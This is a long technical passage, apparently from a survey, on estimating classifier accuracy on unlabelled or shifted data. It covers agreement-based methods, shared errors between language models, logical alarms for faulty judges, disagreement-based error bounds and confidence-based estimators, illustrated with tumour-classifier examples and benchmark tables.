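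Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, derived the three-classifier formula above. It requires errors to be independent across all the images, not just within each class. For example, suppose three classifiers each get 90% of tumours and 70% of healthy images right, like the tumour classifier at hospital A, and half the images show a tumour. If errors are independent within each class, two classifiers are both wrong on 1% of the tumours and 9% of the healthy images, or 5% overall. If errors were independent across all the images, this would be 20% × 20% = 4%. Healthy images are harder for all three classifiers, so their errors coincide more often than the formula assumes, and it estimates an accuracy of 82% when the truth is 80%.

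Corrada-Emmanuel (2023), in *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents*, calls the formula incorrect for this reason. That is too harsh, since the formula follows from the assumption Platanios and colleagues state. But their assumption is unrealistic, because most classifiers are less accurate on one class than the other.

Jaffe and colleagues need independence only within each class. They code the two answers as +1 and −1 and calculate the covariance of two classifiers' predictions, which is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. If b is the share of positive examples minus the share of negative ones, then

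cov_ij = (1 − b²)(2π_i − 1)(2π_j − 1)

where π is balanced accuracy, the average of a classifier's accuracies on the two classes. In the example, two classifiers agree on 70% of the images, so the average product is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Each predicts a tumour for 60% of the images, so each average is 0.2. The covariance is 0.4 − 0.04 = 0.36. Since b is 0, the balanced accuracy is 80%, which is correct. A second formula then recovers the 90% and 70%.

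If the class frequencies are unknown, the method estimates them from how the answers of each group of three classifiers vary together. It also assumes that more than half of the classifiers are better than random. Jaffe and colleagues prove that the method's errors shrink in proportion to 1/√n for n unlabelled examples, the same rate as with a labelled sample.

A test of the method used 19,000 telescope records and ten classifiers, each trained on its own 200 examples to separate gamma rays from background. Weighting the classifiers' votes by their estimated accuracies gave a balanced accuracy about 2 points higher than the method in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013), which ranks classifiers but does not estimate their separate error rates. The gain is useful, but accuracy estimates can be several points off and still be good enough for weighting votes.

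*Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2016) applies the idea to a single model. It assumes that each input splits into three parts that are independent given the label, and that the model's score is a sum with one term for each part. The method then uses the three terms in place of three classifiers. The target data need not resemble the source data, so the method can handle changes that are neither covariate shift nor label shift. It cannot detect a change in which two classes swap names. Two parts are not enough to identify the error rate, just as two classifiers are not enough.

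In their experiment, Steinhardt and Liang built each image from three pictures of the same handwritten digit, taking every third pixel from each picture. They then dimmed parts of the image by varying amounts. The estimates followed the true loss closely even under heavy dimming, but the construction guaranteed that the assumption held. In ordinary images, the parts are related in other ways. For instance, people write a 4 in several ways, and the top half of the digit shows which one the writer used. The method can allow for such subtypes if the model's outputs contain enough information to tell them apart.

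Platanios and colleagues acknowledge that competing classifiers' errors are usually not independent, and offer a version of their method that doesn't assume they are. For N classifiers, this version has N more unknowns than equations. The unknowns are the classifiers' individual error rates and the rates at which groups of them are wrong together. Infinitely many solutions fit, and the method picks the one in which errors are as close to independent as possible. On two real datasets, its estimates were within a few points of the true accuracies. One dataset came from a system that decides whether a phrase names a city, a fruit or a vehicle. Some of the system's classifiers use the spelling of the phrase and others use the surrounding words, so their errors may well have had different causes.

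This version would not help in the three-classifier example, where it would again return 78%, 92% and 78% because those accuracies fit the data with no dependence. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) later added logical rules, such as that nothing is both a city and a vehicle. A set of predictions that breaks a rule must contain an error. The resulting estimates were within a few percent of the truth on four datasets.

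### Do models make independent errors?

In *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data*, Corrada-Emmanuel searched three standard datasets for trios of classifiers with nearly independent errors, which he describes as rare. He solved equations that assume the errors are independent within each class and have two candidate solutions. He then discarded trios whose solutions were impossible, such as an accuracy above 100%. The estimates from the remaining trios were sometimes within 1 percentage point of the true values, but he found even slight correlation hard to handle. A possible solution also doesn't prove that the errors are independent, since the mistaken estimates of 78%, 92% and 78% would pass this check.

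In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) directly measured shared errors in language models. They asked 15 openly available models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion weights, to judge claims from five datasets as true or false. This gave 498 combinations of two models and a dataset. They used each model's yes-or-no answers and a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict from the model's internal activations whether a claim is true.

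Errors were far from independent. The share of false claims that both models accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are now the two error rates on false claims and ρ is the correlation between the errors. The first term is what independence predicts. For the models' answers, after the researchers adjusted for a tendency to say yes, that term averaged 9.3%, but both models accepted 13.3% of false claims. For one kind of probe, the figures were 5.4% and 9.1%, and errors were positively correlated in every one of the 498 combinations.

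Choosing models from different families lowered the correlation for these probes from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In the three-classifier example, the shared errors amount to a correlation of about 0.33, which was enough to move the best classifier from first place to last. Gorbett and colleagues found correlations that large between real models. They also cite earlier work in which errors became more correlated as models became more capable, and a study in which nine language models used as judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

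The researchers also used the Dawid–Skene model to estimate an upper limit on the rate of shared errors. On film reviews, the estimated limit was below the true rate for most pairs of classifiers. The model attributes agreement between classifiers to correct answers, so it underestimates the errors they share.

Next, Gorbett and colleagues tried to identify which claims accepted by both models were false. A detector trained on labelled examples of shared errors reached an AUROC of 0.82. A score based on how close the less certain probe was to its cut-off reached 0.77. This score needed no labelled examples of shared errors, although the probes themselves were trained on labels. On datasets left out of training, AUROC fell to between 0.64 and 0.66. That is better than guessing, but somebody without labels would need the detector to work on new datasets like these.

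Agreement between two classifiers can give a correct accuracy estimate even when they share errors. *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) shows that agreement equals the first classifier's accuracy whenever the first is wrong on exactly half of the second's mistakes. In its example, two classifiers each get two of four examples right, share one error, and agree on two examples, so accuracy and agreement are both 50%. If their errors were independent, agreement would equal the first classifier's accuracy only if the first were at chance or the second were perfect. Some correlation can therefore help, but checking whether the amount is right takes labels. Benchmark studies test whether real models show "agreement-on-the-line", a pattern in which agreement and accuracy rise and fall together across many models.

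### Ruling out accuracies without assuming independence

Contradictions can prove that errors exist without any assumption about independence. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of two claims, that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and if two models both accept both, they share an error. Suppose that out of 100 such pairs of claims, two models both accept the false claim in 10 pairs and also both accept the true one in 6 of those. Those 6 shared errors can be proved without labels. In the other 4 pairs, the models are consistent but wrong, which looks the same as being consistent and right. The check therefore finds fewer shared errors when models rarely contradict themselves. With the models' answers adjusted as before, it found between 30% and 78% of shared errors, depending on the dataset.

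*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) applies similar reasoning to any set of predictions. It begins with a single classifier that labels ten items "tumour" or "no tumour". An evaluation lists how many items truly belong to each class and how many of each the classifier got right. Before anyone sees the classifier's answers, 286 evaluations are possible. If it says "tumour" four times and "no tumour" six times, between zero and four of the "tumour" answers are right and between zero and six of the "no tumour" answers are right, which leaves 5 × 7 = 35 evaluations. For 1,000 items, the count falls from about 168 million to about a quarter of a million. But the remaining evaluations still range from every answer wrong to every answer right.

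A second classifier can narrow the range of possible accuracies. If two classifiers disagree on 20% of the images, at least one of them is wrong on each of those images, so their error rates add up to at least 20% and their average accuracy is at most 90%. If they agree on every image, any accuracy from 0% to 100% remains possible.

*A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj, 2024) describes an alarm that can prove a failure but does not estimate accuracy. The standard is that every classifier must be right on more than half of each class. Nobody knows how many items belong to each class, so the method checks every possible number. If no number lets all the classifiers meet the standard, at least one must be failing.

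Suppose classifier 1 flags 80 of 100 images as tumours and classifier 2 flags 20. Classifier 2 can catch more than half of the tumours only if there are fewer than 40. Classifier 1 calls 20 images healthy, so it can be right on more than half of the healthy images only if there are fewer than 40 of them, which means more than 60 tumours. No number of tumours satisfies both conditions, so the alarm goes off, though it does not show which classifier is at fault. If classifier 1 had flagged 60 images, any number of tumours from 21 to 39 would have satisfied both conditions, and the alarm would not have gone off.

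Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues stress that the alarm can never prove that all the classifiers work, and that it misses failures they all share. Two classifiers that each flag 50 of the 100 images would not set it off even if both were 30% accurate.

Corrada-Emmanuel also tried the method on 25 comparisons of chatbot answers. The dataset's creators and the language model GPT-4 had each graded every comparison as a win for one side or a tie. The creators called 10 ties and GPT-4 called 3. He checked all 351 possible counts of the true answers and found that any required accuracy above about 46% would set off the alarm. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) uses a requirement of 50% with the same two graders. Judged against human experts, GPT-4 was right on only about 14% of the ties. The alarm was therefore correct, but the 46% limit was far above GPT-4's actual accuracy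 on ties.

### A bound from a critic

In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) use disagreement to put an upper limit on one classifier's target error. They train a second classifier, called a critic, to agree with the original on source images and disagree with it on target images. Training the critic takes no labels, since its predictions are compared only with the original's.

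The derivation begins with the fact that a classifier's error rate is its rate of disagreement with the true labels. Write D_target(f, h) and D_source(f, h) for how often classifiers f and h disagree on target and source data. The disagreement discrepancy is the difference between them:

Δ(f, h) = D_target(f, h) − D_source(f, h)

If y stands for the true labels, then by definition

target error of f = source error of f + Δ(f, y)

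The last term is unknown because the target has no labels. The method assumes that the critic h has at least as large a discrepancy as the true labels do, so that Δ(f, y) ≤ Δ(f, h). Replacing one with the other gives

target error of f ≤ source error of f + Δ(f, h)

Everything on the right can be measured on held-out source data and unlabelled target data. The full bound adds an allowance for sampling error. For n_S source examples, n_T target examples and a failure probability δ, the allowance is

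√( (n_S + 4n_T) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T) )

With δ at 1%, it is about 11 points for 1,000 examples of each kind and 3.4 points for 10,000.

The tumour classifier that uses only cell density, with its source error of 20%, is a simple example. A critic that uses only the same feature can copy the classifier, reverse it, always predict "tumour" or always predict "no tumour". The critic that always predicts "no tumour" disagrees with the classifier on every high-density image. These are 78% of hospital B's images and 60% of hospital A's, so its discrepancy is 18 points, the largest of the four. Leaving out the sampling allowance, the bound is an error of at most 20% + 18% = 38%, or an accuracy of at least 62%. Both accuracies worked out earlier for hospital B, 77.75% under covariate shift and 86% under label shift, satisfy it. If hospital B reversed the meaning of the labels after the covariate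 shift, accuracy would be about 22% and the bound would be wrong.

The bound is useful only if the critic is restricted. If the critic could use any rule, and the source and target images looked different, it could match the classifier's labels on every source image and differ on every target image, which would make the bound worthless. Rosenfeld and Garg restrict it to linear functions of the network's internal features or of its logits, the raw scores it gives each class. They argue that the true labelling is unlikely to be worse for the classifier than the worst of these simple rules, because nobody chose the target data to make the classifier fail.

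A restricted critic can also miss a real failure. In the earlier example of alternating points on a line, a critic that can only cut the line in one place would find almost no discrepancy, so the method would estimate an error near 0% when the true error is 100%.

Rosenfeld and Garg point out that, apart from sampling error, their assumption is equivalent to the bound itself. The proof therefore cannot show that the bound will hold, so the evidence has to come from tests with hidden labels. They ran such tests on 11 image datasets, and the results depended on what the critic could use and how the classifier had been trained.

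| Critic uses | Training method | Bound held | Average gap from true error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal features | Ordinary and other non-adversarial | 100% | 28 points |
| Logits | Ordinary and other non-adversarial | 98.9% | 15 points |
| Internal features | Domain-adversarial | 100% | 19 points |
| Logits | Domain-adversarial | 75% | 9 points |

Domain-adversarial training pushes a network to make its representations of source and target images hard to tell apart. This also makes it hard for a critic to behave differently on the two, so Rosenfeld and Garg had expected the assumption to fail more often for networks trained this way. Confidence-based estimates in the same tests were often closer to the true accuracy, but the best of them avoided overestimating it in only 30% of cases. Leaving out the sampling allowance cut the logit version's average gap from 15 points to 8 for classifiers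 without domain-adversarial training, but the bound then held in only 76% of cases.

A small labeled sample can also give a lower bound on accuracy, with no assumption about the shift. For a classifier that is 80% accurate, labeling about 55 randomly chosen examples is enough to put a 99% confidence lower bound roughly 15 points below the true accuracy. The critic's bound is therefore most useful when even 55 labels can't be obtained, or when someone has to check very many classifiers or hospitals.

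## Benchmark tests of estimates from a model's own outputs

Most label-free methods give a single estimate of accuracy instead of a bound, and the simplest need only the classifier's output probabilities. No such method can work under every shift, so researchers have measured how well each one does on realistic shifts. They take labeled target datasets, compute the estimate without the labels, and then use the labels to find the true accuracy.

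### Average confidence

The simplest estimator averages the classifier's confidence over the target data. In *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, Guillory, Shankar and colleagues tested it on 12 kinds of network trained to name the objects in photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection. The six target datasets showed the same kinds of object in newly gathered photographs, video frames, sketches and artworks. Accuracy on these datasets averaged 23 points lower than on held-out ImageNet photographs. Average confidence differed from actual accuracy by 9.2 points and was typically too high.

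Neural networks tend to be overconfident even on source data, and developers can correct that part of the error with held-out labels. They usually do this by temperature scaling, which divides the network's logits by a constant T before turning them into probabilities. A T above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together without changing which class has the highest probability, and the developer picks the T that best matches confidence to accuracy on source data. When Garg and colleagues applied temperature scaling to an ImageNet network, the error of average confidence as an estimate of accuracy under natural shifts fell from 18.1 points to 6.0. On a set of satellite images, it fell from 33.5 to 12.8.

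The remaining error comes from overconfidence that appears only on target data. Suppose a classifier assigns 80% confidence to every image, but is right on 85% of sharp images and 60% of blurred ones. At hospital A, 80% of the images are sharp, so accuracy is 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 60% = 80% and the classifier is perfectly calibrated. At hospital B, only 20% are sharp, so accuracy is 65% while average confidence is still 80%. More labelled images from hospital A would not help, because the classifier is already calibrated there.

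This is an ordinary covariate shift, since a sharp or blurred image is as easy to classify at one hospital as at the other. In the earlier cell-density example, average confidence estimated accuracy correctly under covariate shift because each confidence level belonged to one kind of image. Here, two kinds of image have the same confidence, and their proportions change.

Average confidence also cannot fall below 1/K when there are K classes, because the highest of K probabilities is at least 1/K. In a two-class problem, the estimate is therefore at least 50%, even if the classifier gets every image wrong.

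### Difference of confidences

Guillory and colleagues proposed using the change in average confidence instead of its level:

estimated accuracy = held-out accuracy − (average confidence on source − average confidence on target)

Suppose hospital A's classifier is 80% accurate on held-out images with an average confidence of 90%, and its average confidence at hospital B is 84%. Average confidence gives an accuracy estimate of 84% for hospital B, which is higher than the accuracy at hospital A. The difference of confidences method subtracts the 6-point drop in confidence from the 80% accuracy at A, giving 74%. This is correct if confidence exceeds accuracy by 10 points at both hospitals. If the true accuracy at B is 65%, the estimate is 9 points too high.

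On the six natural datasets, this simple version was off by 7.2 points on average. A second version cut the average error to 5.0 points by allowing accuracy to fall faster or more slowly than confidence. It distorts labelled source images with effects such as blur or noise, then fits a line that predicts the change in accuracy from the change in confidence. If accuracy on the distorted images fell by 1.5 points for each point that confidence fell, the estimate for hospital B would be 80% − 9% = 71%.

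The fitted version estimated accuracy better than average confidence did for every network but one, which had been trained on heavily distorted images. Guillory and colleagues suggest that fitting the line on artificial distortions may make the estimates worse when a network was trained to cope with them.

Both versions did badly on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because an ImageNet classifier got them wrong. The networks' accuracy was 87 points lower there than on ImageNet. Average confidence was off by 47.6 points and the fitted difference of confidences by 38.9. Fitting the line on natural shifts instead of artificial ones reduced the error to 29.3 points, still far too large to be useful.

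### Average thresholded confidence

Garg and colleagues' method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), counts confident predictions instead of averaging their confidence. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of held-out source examples above it equals the model's accuracy on those examples. It then estimates target accuracy as the share of target examples above the same threshold.

Suppose held-out accuracy at hospital A is 80%. The threshold is then the confidence that 80% of hospital A's images exceed, say 0.62. If 65% of hospital B's images have a confidence above 0.62, the estimated accuracy at hospital B is 65%.

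ATC does not assume that every prediction below the threshold is wrong. Some are right, and some predictions above it are wrong. The estimate is correct whenever these two groups are the same size, because

estimate − true accuracy = share above the threshold and wrong − share below it and right

The threshold is set so that, on the source data, the share of images above it equals the classifier's accuracy. Among 1,000 images from hospital A, for example, 110 mistakes above the threshold might cancel 110 correct answers below it. Suppose hospital B also has 1,000 images, with 290 mistakes among the 650 above the threshold and 200 correct answers among the 350 below it. True accuracy is then 56%, so the estimate of 65% is 9 points too high. A shift that adds more mistakes above the threshold than correct answers below it therefore makes the estimate too high.

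Garg and colleagues prove that the cancellation holds exactly in a simplified problem with two features. One feature always determines the label, while the other usually matches it, and the shift changes how often it does. A classifier that relies partly on the second feature makes all its mistakes on examples where that feature is misleading. Its low-confidence predictions also fall on those examples, and there are as many of them as there are mistakes. Making misleading examples more common increases both numbers by the same factor, so the same threshold still works. However, if the range of the first feature shrinks in the target data, the two numbers can differ, and ATC then overestimates accuracy.

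The tests of ATC covered many shifts. The image datasets included ImageNet, the smaller CIFAR collections, handwritten and printed digits, satellite pictures, and microscope images of cells. The text datasets were product reviews and online comments. Some shifts were artificial distortions such as blur, and others came from collecting new data. The table gives average estimation errors in points for a selection of these tests, all after temperature scaling. The difference of confidences is the version without a fitted line, and ATC uses negative entropy in place of confidence. Negative entropy depends on the probabilities of all the classes and is highest when one class has nearly all the probability.

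| Target data | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, artificial distortions | 8.5 | 7.9 | 4.9 |
| CIFAR-10, artificial distortions | 11.9 | 11.1 | 3.9 |
| Digits from other sources | 14.8 | 14.6 | 3.5 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Cell microscopy | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Product reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
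| Online comments | 11.0 | 11.0 | 7.1 |
| Living-17, familiar subgroups | 10.5 | 10.1 | 4.2 |
| Living-17, new subgroups | 26.1 | 25.7 | 11.4 |
| Nonliving-26, new subgroups | 29.9 | 29.3 | 18.3 |

ATC had the smallest error of the three in every row, and it also beat a method based on agreement between two networks. But its errors varied widely in size. For a classifier that is 80% accurate, an average error of 0.8 points is about what you would get from labeling 1,600 randomly chosen examples, and 18.3 points is about what you would get from labeling three.

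The largest errors came from datasets with new subgroups. Living-17 and Nonliving-26 group ImageNet's categories into broader classes, and the classifier trains on only some of the categories within each class. It might learn "bear" from brown bears and then have to recognise polar bears. Yu and colleagues give a general reason why confidence-based methods estimate accuracy poorly when the mix of subgroups changes. A network can learn a pattern that works for the subgroups common in training and apply it just as confidently to others where it fails, which produces the extra confident mistakes that raise ATC's estimate.

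Temperature scaling usually helped ATC as well. On ImageNet's artificial distortions, however, it raised the error of the entropy version from 2.6 to 4.9 points, while it lowered the error of the plain-confidence version from 3.3 to 2.5. A developer without target labels could not have known which version to prefer.

### Classes that are rare in training

The methods described so far apply one correction to all predictions, although a classifier can be overconfident about one class and underconfident about another. Suppose that on 1,000 images at hospital A it predicts "no tumour" 900 times, with 92% confidence and 90% accuracy, and "tumour" 100 times, with 60% confidence and 78% accuracy. The two errors cancel, and overall confidence and accuracy are both 88.8%. If it makes 500 predictions of each kind at hospital B, with the same confidence and accuracy for each kind as at hospital A, average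 confidence is 76% but accuracy is 84%.

In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) present MOVAL, a tool that corrects each class separately. For ATC, they set a separate threshold for each predicted class so that the share of that class's predictions above it matches their accuracy on source data. They make the same change to temperature scaling and the difference of confidences. MOVAL then averages the estimates from three methods, which may use entropy or other scores instead of confidence.

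They tested it on classifiers that had seen very different numbers of examples of each class. For two of the tests, they thinned out the CIFAR training images until the most common class had 100 times as many as the rarest, then measured accuracy on 95 distorted versions of the test set. The other test used a classifier for seven kinds of skin lesion and seven collections of images from other institutions. These are the average errors in points, with plain confidence as the score for every method except MOVAL's combination:

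| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 32.6 | 46.7 | 20.8 |
| Average confidence, temperature scaling | 6.5 | 6.1 | 11.0 |
| Difference of confidences | 11.7 | 9.0 | 15.3 |
| ATC | 4.1 | 4.2 | 8.3 |
| ATC, temperature scaling | 5.0 | 2.7 | 6.9 |
| ATC, temperature scaling, separate for each class | 2.8 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| MOVAL's combination of three methods | 2.8 | 2.5 | 3.9 |

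Uncorrected average confidence was useless here, and even ATC was off by about 8 points on the skin lesions. Correcting each class separately removed much of the error. Combining methods worked best on the skin lesions, but Li and colleagues chose different methods to combine for each task and measure. A hospital with only source labels would have less to guide that choice.

Accuracy can be high even when a classifier ignores rare classes, so Li and colleagues also estimated F1 score and sensitivity. The F1 score is high only if the classifier finds most of the true cases in a class and most of its predictions of that class are right. Across the three classification tasks, the best older method's F1 estimates were off by 20.6 points and MOVAL's by 14.8. For sensitivity, the share of true cases that the classifier finds, the errors were 19.4 and 15.8 points. A hospital therefore can't rely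 on these estimates to learn how many melanomas its classifier misses, even if the estimate of overall accuracy is good.

Separate corrections for each predicted class also do little when class frequencies change sharply. When the CIFAR-10 target data contained only the two rarest classes, these corrections reduced the average error from 27.0 points to 21.7. They assume that a prediction of "tumour" is right as often as before, but this share changes when tumours become more or less common. The label-shift methods from the proofs avoid this problem because they assume instead that the error rates within each true class stay the same.

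Li and colleagues designed MOVAL for changes in scanner, protocol or site. They warn against using it when the labelling criteria or the patient population has changed, and recommend checking a small labelled sample from the target if the shift might be severe. About 60 labelled source images per class were enough for stable estimates.

### The spread of predictions across classes

Confidence Optimal Transport, which Li and colleagues plan to add to MOVAL, uses the class proportions in the source data as well as the classifier's probabilities. It assigns one label to each target example so that the labels overall have the same proportions as in the source data. Among all such assignments, it picks the one with the highest average classifier probability for the assigned labels. The estimated error rate is one minus that average.

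Suppose the classifier labels 70 of 100 images "tumour" and 30 "no tumour", always with 90% confidence, but half of the source images showed a tumour. To match that proportion, the method must move 20 images from "tumour" to "no tumour", a label the classifier gave a probability of 10%. The estimated accuracy is then 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%, below the average confidence of 90%. Without the condition on proportions, each image would keep its most probable label and the estimate would equal average confidence. The condition can therefore lower the estimate but never raise it, which helps if the classifier has started to label too many images as one class.

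The method makes the estimate worse if that class really has become more common. In the cell-density example, the classifier labels 78% of hospital B's images "tumour" with 75% confidence and the rest "no tumour" with 87.5% confidence. Half of hospital A's images show a tumour, so the method must move 28% of hospital B's images to "no tumour" and estimates an accuracy of 63.75%. Under label shift, the true accuracy is 86%. Yu and colleagues describe a related estimator that uses the distance between the distributions of predicted and true labels in the target. A user without target labels has to make an assumption about the distribution of true labels.

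Another family of methods computes a norm, a measure of size, for the matrix of predictions. The matrix has one row for each target example and one column for each class, and its entries are the predicted probabilities. The nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values, is large when the predictions are both confident and spread over many classes. Take 100 examples and four classes:

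- If the classifier is certain of every prediction and predicts each class 25 times, the nuclear norm is 20.
- If it is certain of every prediction but always picks the same class, the norm is 10.
- If it gives all four classes a probability of 25% every time, the norm is 5.

Average confidence is 100% in both of the first two cases, so only the nuclear norm shows that the classifier has begun to put everything in one class. Yu and colleagues report that the norm correlates well with accuracy on shifted data. But an unbalanced target dataset also has a low norm, even if every prediction is right.

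Converting a norm to an accuracy requires datasets on which the accuracy is known, because a norm of 14 could correspond to an accuracy of 60% or 80%, depending on the classifier and the task. The same applies to the projection norm, another measure that Yu and colleagues describe. It compares the weights of a network trained on the source data with those of a network trained on target inputs labeled with the classifier's own predictions. A large difference suggests that the data have changed in ways that affect the network.

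### Regression on artificially shifted datasets

Deng and Zheng, in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, create the missing labelled datasets from source images kept out of training. They place the object in each image on a new background and apply three of six changes, such as rotation or a different brightness. The labels stay the same, so they can measure the classifier's accuracy on each altered dataset. They make hundreds or thousands of these datasets, fit a regression that predicts accuracy from a description of the dataset, and apply it to the unlabelled target.

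The simplest description is the Fréchet distance between the altered images and the training images, computed from the network's internal features:

FD = ‖μ_s − μ_t‖² + Tr(Σ_s + Σ_t − 2(Σ_s Σ_t)^½)

Here μ_s and μ_t are the average features of the two datasets, and Σ_s and Σ_t are their covariance matrices, which record how the features vary together. Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The distance is zero if the averages and covariances are the same. Across the artificial datasets, its rank correlation with accuracy was about −0.91, where −1 would mean that a greater distance always goes with a lower accuracy. One version of the method predicts accuracy by fitting a straight line to accuracy against this distance. Another uses a small neural network that also takes the average features and a summary of the covariances as input.

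Deng and Zheng tested both on five real datasets and compared them with a simple rule that counts a prediction as correct if its confidence exceeds a fixed threshold. All figures are percentages, and the rule's threshold is 0.8.

| Target data | True accuracy | Fixed threshold | Straight line | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 25.5 | 8.0 | 26.3 | 27.5 |
| Scanned digits (USPS) | 64.1 | 37.2 | 50.1 | 64.1 |
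| Photographs (Pascal) | 86.1 | 84.3 | 83.9 | 87.8 |
| Photographs (Caltech) | 93.4 | 90.8 | 79.8 | 89.4 |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 88.8 | 86.5 | 83.2 | 91.8 |

The neural network's estimates were never off by much more than 4 points. The fixed threshold of 0.8 did slightly better on the photographs, but its estimate for the scanned digits was 27 points too low. There was no way to tell from the unlabelled data that 0.8 would work for the photographs but not the digits. ATC's contribution was to derive the threshold from held-out accuracy.

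The straight line predicts accuracy from distance alone, and its worst result for photographs was on Caltech. Caltech's pictures have plain backgrounds, which make them very different from the training images but also easy to classify. Because the distance was large, the line predicted an accuracy nearly 14 points too low.

Five datasets are a small test, and the method assumes, as Deng and Zheng acknowledge, that the artificial changes approximate the real ones. Guillory and colleagues tested how much this matters by fitting regressions on one set of artificial distortions and applying them to other shifts. On new artificial distortions, the Fréchet distance was off by 3.9 points on average, about the same as the difference of confidences. A gap between the two appeared only on natural shifts, where the difference of confidences was off by 5.0 points and the Fréchet distance did worse than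 average confidence, which needs no fitting and was off by 9.2.

Garg and colleagues found the same weakness in a fitted difference of confidences when they fitted the line on shifts that left the subgroups unchanged and applied it to data with new subgroups. In one test, fitting cut the estimate's error from 24.4 points to 13.3, but ATC's error was only 10.2 points without any fitting.

An object detector draws a box around each object in a picture and names the object. Its usual score, mean average precision, depends on whether both the boxes and the names are correct. *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability* (Yoo, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) estimates this score from boxes that the detector normally discards. A typical detector first proposes many overlapping boxes and keeps those with the highest confidence. If a kept box has low confidence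 and many rejected boxes surround it, the detector has probably mistaken background for an object. A detection is probably right if the kept box and the rejected boxes around it all have high confidence. A regression fitted on altered datasets estimates the score from measurements of these two patterns.

The method's typical error was 4.6 points for vehicles and 3.6 for pedestrians. Regressions that used ATC instead were off by 9.2 and 6.6 points, and those that used average confidence by 9.3 and 6.0. (These are root-mean-square errors, which give large misses extra weight.)

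Yoo and colleagues also fitted every regression twice, once on images with strong changes in colour, sharpness and rotation, and once on images with noise, fog, blur and similar corruptions, which they considered more realistic. In both cases they tested on unaltered images from a collection left out of the fitting, so only the artificial shifts differed. For vehicles, average errors were more than 50% higher with the supposedly more realistic shifts. The error of their own method rose from 3.5 to 5.7 points, and that of ATC rose from 7.1 to 11.2.

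This kind of regression normally has to be refitted for each new classifier. *Learning to Evaluate* (Pham, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of that work with MetaEvaluator, a small neural network trained on the accuracies of many reference models across many altered, labelled datasets. Its inputs are three measures of distance between source and target data and a short list of numbers describing the model being evaluated. For a new model, only that list has to be fitted, using the model's accuracy on some of those datasets. This takes a minute or two and requires no labels for the target data.

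Pham and colleagues tested MetaEvaluator on five image classifiers that were not among the reference models. Its estimates were off by 3.8 points on average, compared with 11.8 for the method of Deng and Zheng, 16.6 for the difference of confidences and 17.5 for ATC. Results were similar for language models that turn questions into database queries, where MetaEvaluator was off by 3.7 points. It was off by 4.7 points for five models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, for which the researchers could see only the text output.

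These are the best recent results for a broad range of models, but the artificial shifts may have been unusually close to the real ones. Pham and colleagues made about 2.5 million training images by editing pictures from standard vision benchmarks with an image generator, and they report that these images overlap with all six public image datasets they compared them to. A hospital with an unfamiliar scanner could not assume that its scans would overlap with the training images in the same way.

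### Which way the errors run, and how much the benchmark matters

When accuracy falls, confidence usually falls by less, so methods based on confidence tend to overestimate accuracy. In Li and colleagues' tests, average confidence consistently overestimated both accuracy and the other measures. Pham and colleagues found that the difference of confidences and ATC systematically overestimate accuracy, and confidence-based methods usually did the same in Rosenfeld and Garg's tests. The error is larger when accuracy drops further. In Guillory and colleagues' tests, average confidence was off by 9 points when accuracy had dropped by 23, and by 48 points when it had dropped by 87.

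The underestimates have identifiable causes. Deng and Zheng's rule used a threshold that was too strict for digits, their straight-line fit predicted low accuracy on pictures that were unfamiliar but not difficult, and optimal transport gives estimates that are too low when the class proportions have changed. If a hospital's confidence-based method estimates that accuracy has fallen from 80% to 70%, the true fall is probably at least that large. An estimate that stays at 80% is weak evidence that accuracy has held up, because a shift that causes confident mistakes would produce the same estimate.

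The size of the error is much harder to predict. ATC's average error was 0.8 points on Garg and colleagues' natural ImageNet shifts and 17.5 points on Pham and colleagues' images. Even the ranking of methods changes between studies. ATC beat the difference of confidences in all of Garg and colleagues' comparisons but did slightly worse than it in Pham and colleagues' comparisons, and it did worse than average confidence in pedestrian detection. In each of these studies, the researchers proposed a method, chose the datasets, ran the rival methods and found their own method best overall.

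A hospital therefore has to find the benchmark whose shift is closest to its own. For skin images from a new institution, it can use Li and colleagues' results, where the error was about 4 points for MOVAL and 8 for ATC. For kinds of lesion absent from the training data, the closest comparison is with Garg and colleagues' new subgroups, where ATC's average error ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points. The hospital may not know which situation it is in, because when the classifier labels an unfamiliar lesion with high confidence, its outputs look just like those for a familiar one.

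## Comparisons of many models: held-out accuracy against accuracy on new data

Accuracy on the target usually differs from held-out accuracy, so the simplest label-free estimate, which assumes they are equal, is usually wrong. The two might still be related in a regular way. To check, researchers train many models on the same source data, measure each one's accuracy on labelled source and target data, and plot one accuracy against the other.

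### Accuracy on the line

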